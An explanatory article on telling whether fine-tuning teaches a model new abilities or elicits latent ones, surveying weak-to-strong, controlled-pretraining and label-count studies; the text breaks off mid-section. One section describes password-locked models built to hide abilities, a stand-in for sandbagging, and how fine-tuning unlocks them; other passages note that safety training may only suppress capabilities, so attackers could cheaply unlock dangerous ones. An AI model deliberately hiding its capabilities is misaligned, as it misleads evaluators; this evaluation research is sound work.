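# How to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model something new or brought out what it already knew

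## What is the difference between eliciting knowledge and teaching it?

Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. It often raises the model's score on the task it is trained for, but it can be hard to tell where the gain came from. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of four-option chemistry questions correctly, when guessing would get 25% right. A developer then fine-tunes it on 1,000 similar questions with correct answers, and it scores 85% on new questions.

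The 1,000 examples may have taught the model chemistry by supplying facts, or a way of working through the problems, that it lacked. Or the model may have already learned the chemistry from textbooks and forum posts in its original training text, and the test failed to bring it out. A model trained only to continue text may follow a question with another question, as an exam paper does, or with a confused student's request for help. If the model already knew the chemistry, the examples mainly showed it what kind of continuation counts as an answer.

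Researchers call it teaching, or new learning, when fine-tuning adds knowledge or skill that the model lacked, and elicitation when fine-tuning gets the model to use what it already had. An ability that the model has but doesn't show under ordinary prompting is called a latent capability. Fine-tuning can also do both. If a model's score rises by 45 points, for example, 30 might come from elicitation and 15 from teaching.

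Test scores from before and after fine-tuning can't show whether the model learned something new or already knew it, because both explanations fit the same scores. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training, since a test measures only the behavior the model shows. Accuracy can then rise with more data in either case. A bigger test would measure the gain more precisely but wouldn't show where it came from.

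### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the adjustable strengths of the connections between them. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The base model is the model after pretraining and before the fine-tuning under study.

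In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training the model on example inputs paired with the outputs they want, as with the 1,000 chemistry questions. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own attempts and makes the rewarded ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final number matches the known answer, so nobody has to write out example solutions.

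Neither the training method nor the score shows whether fine-tuning taught a model something new. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject the view that SFT only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers new abilities. The examples in SFT may come from a stronger model and contain behavior that the base model would hardly ever have produced. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model, and when that penalty is strong, the training mostly makes rare answers common.

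Developers can also choose how much of the network to train. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights that they train while the original weights stay fixed. Suppose one layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter adds to it the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Training then changes only the 65,536 numbers in the thin tables, about 0.4% as many as in the original table.

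A model's weights stay the same after training ends, but its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input, vary with the input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations of a frozen model, one whose weights they don't change. For example, they might run thousands of chemistry statements through the base model, record the activations, and train a probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carried information about which were true, regardless of how the model itself would answer.

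Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A failure on a single try may therefore reflect a low success rate rather than inability. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

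### Why the origin of a gain matters

If the questions were about making a nerve agent instead of school chemistry, the origin of the 45 points would matter for public safety. Several AI developers have safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one such commitment, under which a developer adds security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer who tests the model as it stands sees a score of 40%. If the other 45 points are latent, that score understates the risk, because someone else may be able to unlock them with little effort.

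Donoway and colleagues write that bringing out a latent capability may take so little data and computing power that people with limited resources could do it, while teaching a new capability presents a higher and more predictable barrier. In the experiments in *Bits That Count*, a single training example was sometimes enough to bring out a latent capability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) refer to numerous cases in which people drew latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites arguments that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses existing capabilities without removing them.

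Evaluators respond by trying to bring out the capabilities themselves. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods. Evaluators can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, or fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also lists fine-tuning, and sets the expected effort in line with the resources of the attackers the developer has in mind.

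But an evaluator who fine-tunes faces the same ambiguity as in the chemistry example. If the gain came from elicitation, the 85% score measures an ability the model already had. If it came from teaching, the score shows what an attacker could achieve by training the model on 1,000 correct answers about nerve agents, and an attacker who has those answers has already overcome much of the difficulty.

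The distinction also matters for how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. A supervisor has to know something to teach it to a model, but rough and partly mistaken guidance may be enough to elicit what the model already knows, as long as the guidance makes clear which task the model should perform.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023 a team at OpenAI tested this hope. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used small models to stand in for human supervisors and large models to stand in for future superhuman systems. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels and used that score as the ceiling, the best the large model could do on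 the task.

The large student model might have learned to copy its weak teacher, including the teacher's errors, since the training rewards exactly that. Burns and colleagues had reason to expect more, arguing that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions. The teacher would then only need to "elicit what the strong model already knows", without teaching it anything. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms the teacher.

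Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the ceiling is the 85% that the chemistry model reached with correct labels. A small model that scores 55% labels the training questions, and the large model scores 70% after training on those labels. The PGR is (70 − 55) / (85 − 55), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the large model only matched the small one, and 1 if it reached the ceiling. The formula doesn't use the large model's original score of 40%.

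Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with base models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 language classification datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Adding a training term that strengthened the student's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but above 40% for some pairs of models closer in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

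Students that beat their teachers must have got some questions right that the teachers got wrong, and they cannot have copied those answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that the answers come from pretraining, though training may also average out a teacher's scattered errors. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post named after the paper, compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. Burns and colleagues also warned that their results might be too optimistic. The pretraining text probably contained simple science questions much like those in one of the datasets, whereas future models may have abilities that no text demonstrated to them, and these could be harder to elicit.

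They suggested that the result on chatbot replies was poor because base models may not represent the comparison clearly or prominently. They call this property salience, and it makes elicitation a matter of degree. On the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels read the answers from the base model's activations with 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. After fine-tuning on the weak teacher's flawed labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, so even those labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations.

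Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result of this kind for small two-layer networks. Pretraining gives their strong model the region of *s* dimensions that contains the relevant feature, but not the feature's exact direction within it. The model then learns the direction from the weak model's outputs, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as *s*^(3/2), regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. Awano and Suzuki count this as elicitation, but the model gains the direction during training, so the classification depends largely on how one defines the term.

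The experiment has since become a testbed for automated research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days tuning known methods on a task of judging chat replies and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, so a student trained without correct labels nearly matched one trained with them. However, the agents could submit their predictions for scoring without limit. Their best method also recovered most of the gap in mathematics (0.94) and about half in coding (0.47).

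One of the agents' top methods raised the score of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, by half a point, which is within the noise. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model could do, because they only asked it for a one-word choice between A and B. This is the reverse of the chemistry problem. A flat score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the attempt to elicit it was poor.

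### The tests

To find out where a gain came from, researchers have to measure something besides the score. Some measure how much training the gain required. Donoway and colleagues measure it in bits, using excess description length (EDL), the generalizable information a model absorbs from its training labels. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights instead, and finds that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Other researchers test the model before fine-tuning, or check what else changed along with the score.

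| Test | What it measures | Result that researchers read as elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label count | How many labeled examples the model needs to reach a given score | A handful is enough |
| Bits absorbed (EDL) | How much generalizable information the model takes from its training labels | A large gain from very few bits |
| Trainable parameters | How many weights must be free to change | A tiny number, or a small LoRA adapter, yields most of the gain |
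| Probe | Whether the frozen base model's activations carry the answer | A simple probe reads the answer before fine-tuning |
| Learning speed | How quickly the model fits different kinds of facts | The model fits the material quickly |
| Breadth of generalization | How far a change spreads beyond the training examples | Narrow training changes behavior broadly |
| Internal change | How far, and where, weights and activations move | Small changes that reuse existing features |
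| Repeated sampling (pass@k) | Whether the base model ever produces the right answer | Given enough tries, the base model solves what the fine-tuned model solves |
| Weak supervision (PGR) | How much of the gap the student closes with flawed labels | The student clearly outperforms its teacher |

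## How can the right answer be known in advance?

Each test in the table uses a measurement to judge where a gain came from, and that judgment can be wrong. Suppose 20 labeled examples raise the chemistry model from 40% to 85%. A developer may conclude that the model already knew the chemistry, but the result doesn't confirm it. To find out how far to trust such a test, researchers have to try it on models when they know what those models knew before fine-tuning. Public models are poorly suited to this because nobody can list everything a model might have learned from trillions of words of web text.

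Researchers can know the right answer in advance by creating the test cases themselves. One way is to take a model that has an ability and train it to stop showing that ability. If a few examples then restore the ability, they are very unlikely to have taught it from scratch. Another way, called controlled pretraining, is to pretrain a new model on data the researchers generated, so they know what the data left out.

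### Hiding an ability that is present

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. For the coding version, they fine-tuned a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to write good programs. They also trained a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model to imitate those programs, so that it made a real but usually poor attempt at each problem. Then they trained the original 7-billion-parameter model to give the good programs when the prompt contained the password and the poor ones when it didn't. The locked model codes badly by default, and its score with the password shows how well it can code. They built similar locks for competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

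They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. The ability was present in both cases, so the number of examples needed depends partly on the format of the answers.

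The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked model ended up scoring higher than Llama 7B but often far below its own score with the password. An evaluator with only mediocre examples could therefore underestimate a model, no matter how many they had.

Unlocking one ability often unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as one group of mathematics topics. The models usually recovered as much performance as they did when trained on demonstrations from every area. This held even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker. Unlocking spread less evenly on the multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correct answers in general may be more salient to the model than correct answers in a particular area such as biology.

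Reinforcement learning was less reliable, because the model has to get something right before it can be rewarded. On coding and bug explanations, it recovered most of the hidden performance as long as the model's default attempts were good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the model had learned to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model's very bad answers. When the lock made the model produce random tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), reinforcement learning couldn't begin to improve it. The model had the ability in every case, so a failed run of reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

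Hofstätter and colleagues made the hiding harder to undo by adding a lock based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations on chosen inputs. They then compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes the activations directly while the model runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the real ability behind both kinds of lock, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning got past the circuit-breaking lock. Combining techniques also seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

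An artificially locked ability may still be a poor stand-in for knowledge that a model picked up from its training text but doesn't use. Greenblatt and colleagues were concerned because they had added their locks by fine-tuning, which Jain and colleagues had found to make only superficial changes. So they also trained small models (18 million parameters) from scratch on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

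Other differences are harder to remove. A password is a simple switch, while a natural ability may stay hidden for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The locked model was also trained to give the good answers, which probably makes them easier to bring back. And it is built to have a prompt that brings out its ability, whereas a base model may know some chemistry that no reasonable prompt would bring out. Most of these differences make the locked model the easier case. A method that fails on it will probably also fail on natural latent knowledge, but success with one demonstration doesn't mean that one would be enough for the chemistry model.

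### Building a model that lacks the ability

Researchers can also use controlled pretraining to test the opposite possibility, that later training adds something the model lacked. Most of this work is about reinforcement learning and combinations of skills. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already tries, so it is unlikely to supply a missing fact, but it might get the model to combine familiar steps in a new way.

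In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. In a typical problem, the model works out the number of animals in one zoo from the numbers in others. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach the answer, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

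Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, using 200,000 samples. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, so the training only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points. This gain was largest when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, a range the base model could sometimes solve in 128 attempts. They call this range the model's "edge of competence". Training on these problems also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

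In another experiment they controlled which parts the model had. Pretraining included problems of every length in one setting, such as zoos, but only two-operation problems in a second setting, such as schools. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve long problems in that setting, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used it. At 1%, the model learned to solve them up to 20 operations.

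This is good evidence that the parts have to be present, but weaker evidence of a new skill, because a 15-operation problem needs the same operations as a 10-operation one, only more of them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separate longer problems from new combinations. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They removed every solution of the form A/B + C, and its four-number extensions, from the training puzzles. The public 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still learned to use these forms during reinforcement learning. But the experiment did not control the model's pretraining, and the model could already write such expressions before reinforcement learning, though very rarely for the right puzzle.

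The clearest case of a new combination in a model whose full training is known comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a grammar with 20 letters and rules such as b → dff, which lets a model replace b with dff, or dff with b. They pretrained a small model from scratch on chains of single replacements, then used reinforcement learning to train it to shrink long strings to one letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems could not be solved within that limit one replacement at a time. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

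The base model solved none of the 16 problems at either of the two hardest levels out of five, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Zero successes don't prove that the base model could never solve these problems, but about 16,000 failures per level put its average success rate below roughly 0.02% per attempt, so the training raised that rate a great deal.

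Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, they could also check how the model reached its answers, and they found that it had begun to merge steps. If the rules turn ae into c and bc into a, then bae shrinks to a in two steps, and the model learned to write the result in one. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single replacements by about iteration 12,500. No pretraining example contained one. In a comparison run, the model trained only on its own successful attempts, a method called rejection fine-tuning, and it also found some valid shortcuts but produced many more invalid ones.

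Knowing the individual replacements was not enough for the model to learn the shortcuts. In some versions, pretraining contained fewer runs of consecutive shrinking steps, and the shortcuts never reliably appeared, even in a version with the same overall share of shrinking steps as one that succeeded. The model seems to have needed practice in following one step with the next, so it had arguably learned part of the combination in pretraining.

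The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a public model with 4 billion parameters, when it simplified logic circuits whose gates had invented names. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits too long for step-by-step work, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It also used one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 test circuits, although no demonstration had shown that shortcut and no training problem had required it.

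### Teaching a public model invented parts

Controlled pretraining limits researchers to small models. Teaching a public model some invented skills takes less compute, and the researchers at least control when it learned those. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that transform strings of letters. One of them, func_16, removes repeated letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first wrote worked answers with the definitions in view. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers with the definitions removed, so it had to learn what each meaningless name stood for. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that nest two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)).

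The researchers tested the model on functions that it had learned in the first stage but that hadn't appeared in the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on problems with three nested functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero on both, and rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems never got beyond 2.6% on problems with three.

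The earlier model didn't catch up with more attempts. On problems with five functions, it trailed by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On public benchmarks, though, base models often do catch up with enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that those benchmarks mostly contain problems the base models could already solve, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to add.

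The skill also carried over to Countdown, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of that puzzle. That model solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with about 17% for one that had learned the same basics but had no reinforcement learning. A model without the basics failed completely.

Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already have patterns of composition that reinforcement learning strengthens. Nested function calls are common in code, and Llama models train on plenty of it. The first training stage may also have caused part of the problem. It trained the model on about 116,000 answers to single-function questions, and afterwards the model's most common mistake on three-function problems was to ignore the nesting. Reinforcement learning eliminated that mistake. If the model had only picked up a habit of applying one function, reinforcement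 learning restored an ability it had before.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies instead of functions. Each question combines a fact in the prompt with a fact the model memorized in training. For example, the prompt may name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model has to remember who her business partner is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on the skills of recalling facts and reading them from the prompt, then applied reinforcement learning to the combined questions. Accuracy nearly doubled, and the gain persisted at 512 attempts per question. Models that had learned only one of the two skills didn't improve nearly as broadly.

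A model fine-tuned directly on the combined questions answered 90% correctly when they followed a chain of relations it had seen, but 18% when they involved relations missing from its training questions. Reinforcement learning after that barely improved the model.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new skills when the model already has the separate skills that make them up. They have strong evidence that the separate skills matter, but a model trained on those skills could already answer between 24% and 35% of the combined questions, depending on how unfamiliar they were. Training on just 50 combined examples, whether by reinforcement learning, ordinary fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter, also improved it significantly, so a researcher who judged by the number of labels needed would call the change elicitation.

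### Are the parts enough?

A model can master individual skills without learning to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each, but the models almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also helped with the individual skills, but that training on the skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks. Both results fit those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model improved only when its training problems required composition.

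*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with them. Its model had the individual skills, and reinforcement learning included combined problems with three to five parts, but the model improved only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. The starting difficulty may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, some of which their model could already solve, so it had successes to learn from.

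*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tried to predict what reinforcement learning will do from two measurements of the model taken before training. The first is whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The second is whether it can carry out each part of the solution separately, scored by its accuracy on its weakest part.

Qu's test task uses five-digit strings and two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. For example, F turns 47102 into 71024, and G then turns 71024 into 01024. Each problem chains two to four operations and includes both F and G. Qu gave three small models different amounts of preparation and then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of the 150 test problems each model could solve within 64 attempts, before and after the reinforcement learning.

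| Preparation | Accuracy on F and G alone | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100%, 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 99–100%, 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 95–100%, 0–1% | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G | 100%, 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 100%, 100% | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
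| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 100%, 100% | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

A model's ability to solve complete problems predicted improvement better than its mastery of the separate parts. Predicting improvement whenever the model solved at least one test problem beforehand is right in 17 of the 18 cases, while predicting it whenever the model had mastered both parts is right in 13. The second rule fails for two models that knew F and G perfectly but learned nothing. It also fails for the three models prepared with F and 300 combined examples, which could hardly do G alone but sometimes used it correctly in a full solution. Testing the parts separately can therefore miss a skill that the model can use only within a full solution.

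The only exception to the first rule was Gemma, which solved none of the test problems but improved anyway. Qu then checked the training problems and found that Gemma could solve 6 of 2,000, given 64 attempts at each, which was apparently enough for training to work. Qu acknowledges that measuring the parts has not yet been shown to improve on predictions made from complete solutions alone. The measurements are also of little use for predicting the size of a gain. Qwen3 went from 3% to 38% after one kind of preparation, and Qwen2.5 from 7% to only 32% after another.

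Taken with the other studies, this suggests that reinforcement learning can combine parts a model already has only if the model also solves some of the training problems occasionally. Zhang and colleagues found such problems at the edge of the model's competence, and the grammar model sometimes succeeded on easier levels. Starting from these problems, training can reach combinations that the base model would practically never produce.

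### From toy tasks to web-scale models

The models whose full training history is known are tiny by current standards. Zhang and colleagues used models with 100 million parameters, and the public models in these experiments had at most 8 billion. The tasks, such as Countdown expressions and nested functions, are also unusually easy to split into parts, while a chemistry problem may have several valid solutions that call for different skills. Qu lists this as a limitation, as do Yuan and colleagues.

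Most of these studies also use pass@k to decide whether a skill is new, so they can't serve as an independent check on it. The grammar study provides a better check because researchers could inspect its pretraining data and every step of its solutions.

It is also unclear how thresholds would carry over to web-scale pretraining. In the experiment with two settings, 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, which would be only 0.001% of a corpus of 10 trillion. Zhang and colleagues varied the share while keeping the total fixed, so their result doesn't show whether a model needs a certain share or a certain amount. If a certain amount is enough, a web-trained model could have the necessary parts for very obscure subjects.

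Cheng and colleagues propose testing their method on questions about news from after a model's pretraining cutoff. That would ensure the facts were new to the model, but the model could still have learned from older text how to combine them.

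## Does needing only a few labels show that the knowledge was already there?

Researchers who can't control a model's pretraining data can still measure how many labeled examples it needs to do a task well. They fine-tune copies of the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or more examples, test each copy on new questions, and plot accuracy against the number of labels. Suppose the chemistry model climbs from 40% to 80% with its first 20 labels, and the other 980 add only 5 points. Researchers usually read a steep rise and plateau like this as a sign of elicitation.

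In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) found that training a model on a few dozen or a few hundred questions often helped it answer unrelated ones. They reason that 20 answers, for example, can't contain much information about chemistry. Each label picks one of four options, which is at most two bits of information, and the right answer to a question about acids doesn't help with one about boiling points. They think the best explanation is that the pretrained weights already roughly encoded how to get from a question to its answer, and that fine-tuning made the model use that knowledge in its output.

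### Counting labels on exam questions

Mallen and Belrose compared three models on MMLU exam questions turned into yes-or-no judgments. Training on 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge of Llama-3-8B, but it brought out most of what the larger Llama-3-70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about 16 labels, close to the minimum of 10 that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted.

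Mallen and Belrose call this only weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels, because GPT-4o-mini differed from the Llama models in other ways. OpenAI's service may include its own optimizations, and the company's earlier post-training may have made answers to MMLU questions especially easy to elicit. The Llama models also started with a new, randomly initialized output layer for the yes-or-no answer, so some of their labels went into training that layer, while GPT-4o-mini kept the layer it already used to produce words. As a finished chat model, GPT-4o-mini may have needed few or no examples to interpret the question correctly.

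How researchers present the task also affects how many labels the model needs. On three other classification tasks, Mallen and Belrose took a budget that would buy 65 good labels and spent it on a larger number of cheap, error-prone ones. Accuracy reached 70%, or 75% when they also put two worked examples in every prompt. The quality of those examples made little difference, so they probably didn't supply much knowledge. Mallen and Belrose think the examples made the task more salient to the model. The number of labels needed therefore depends partly on how hard it is for the model to work out what the task is.

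### A few hundred worked solutions

Later studies replaced short labels with full solutions. Ye, Huang and colleagues (*LIMO*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 hard mathematics problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam with 30 problems, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, or from about 5 problems to 17. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 79.4% to 94.8%. Scores also improved on exams in Chinese, although none of the training problems were in Chinese. Training the original model on 100,000 examples from another dataset instead lowered its AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

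Ye and colleagues conclude that the mathematics was already in the model and that the solutions showed it how to use what it knew. To test this, they trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 problems. Its pretraining included less high-quality mathematical material, and it reached only 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar contrast between models of different sizes. Fine-tuning on just 29 reasoning traces, which are long solutions written by the model DeepSeek R1, recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of held-out traces.

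Each study trained all its models on the same data, so the differences must come from the models themselves. That fits elicitation, but it also fits teaching if the stronger model learns faster. A student who has taken calculus will get more out of a physics lecture than a student who hasn't, even if the physics is new to both.

The 817 examples also contained more information than their number suggests. Ye and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per training sequence. If the average solution were 5,000 tokens long, the set would contain about 4 million tokens, while 817 multiple-choice answers would contain only 817 letters. Ye and colleagues also selected the problems from tens of millions of candidates, keeping those that strong reasoning models often failed, and drew on such models and human experts for the solutions.

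The content of those solutions mattered a great deal. In a separate experiment with 500 problems, Ye and colleagues sorted solutions into five quality levels and trained a model on each, using the same number of examples. The best solutions explained each step and checked intermediate results, while the worst only listed basic steps. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on the AIME than the one trained on the worst. The long solutions may have taught the model a method, such as checking its work, or prompted it to use one it already had.

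*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from a similar result with 1,000 examples. It argues that fine-tuning only taught the model to write out reasoning it could already do, and that pretraining therefore sets the upper limit on performance. The claim about fine-tuning is plausible, but the claim about pretraining doesn't follow, because a large gain from a little training doesn't show what further training, or a different kind, could add.

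### One training example

Reinforcement learning can work without written solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using a single problem and its final answer. Training on the best problem they found raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

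Training on another of their problems, which asks for the speed of the wind given its pressure on a sail, worked almost as well. Before training, the model already gave the correct answer, about 12.7, in 58% of 128 attempts. The answer key had 12.8, which is slightly wrong. It is hard to see how the model could have learned to solve hundreds of unrelated problems from this one number.

But a model can get a lot of training from one label. The researchers filled every batch with copies of the same problem, so the model made 1,024 attempts at each step, for up to 2,000 steps. In principle, a model can learn something new from that much practice, as the grammar model did when it discovered shortcuts that no example contained. Having few labels limits how much the model can learn from the answers, but it can still learn from its own attempts.

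Wang and colleagues ran two comparisons that help explain the gain. In one, they did no training and put the sail problem in the prompt, along with a solution the model had written. In the other, they trained the model but rewarded any response with a final answer that a program could read, whether or not the answer was right.

| What the model received | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% |
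| The sail problem with a solution, in the prompt only | 59.0% |
| Training on the sail problem, reward for any readable answer | 65.4% |
| Training on the sail problem, reward for the listed answer | 72.8% |
| Training on 1,209 problems, reward for any readable answer | 65.0% |
| Training on 1,209 problems, reward for correct answers | 73.6% |

The prompting result is better evidence of elicitation than the label count, because prompting left the weights unchanged. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model rose from 51.0% to 75.4% with prompting, not far below the 79.2% it reached after training on the sail problem.

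About 29 of the 37 points the small model gained on the sail problem came from learning to give a readable answer. Before training, it put its final answer in the required box only 60% of the time. It was probably often failing to reach a final answer at all, since up to 40% of its responses on this test ended in repetition. A second model that ignored the boxes when grading gave it nearly the same score, so it wasn't just writing correct answers in the wrong place.

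Donoway and colleagues also distinguish learning a capability from the early burst of improvement that comes from learning a format. Suppose the chemistry model gives a usable answer to only half the questions and gets 80% of those right, for an overall score of 40%. Twenty labels could teach it to answer every question with a letter, and its score might then double without the model getting any better at chemistry. The chemistry was latent in this case, but the number of labels needed reflects how hard the format was to learn. Researchers can remove much of this effect by first training the model on the same format with questions from another subject.

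The remaining gain in the sail experiment, about 7 points, is harder to explain as formatting. Wang and colleagues think it reflects reasoning that was already in the model. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 40.8% to 45.8%, but training on 1,209 problems did no better. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the first model's extra mathematical pretraining, rose from 3.2% to 43.6% with the sail problem alone and to 57.2% with 1,209 problems. Even rewarding the first model for a wrong answer raised its score, so the gain can't all have come from the information in the label.

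### Comparing with a model that doesn't know

A model can also learn quickly because the rule is easy. If the correct option in the chemistry questions were usually the longest one, a few labels might teach the model to choose the longest option. Its score would jump and then level off, but the model would have learned no chemistry. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about the rule behind a dataset. For instance, if the task is to shift every letter of the alphabet by the same amount, seeing D become G rules out 25 of the 26 possible shifts.

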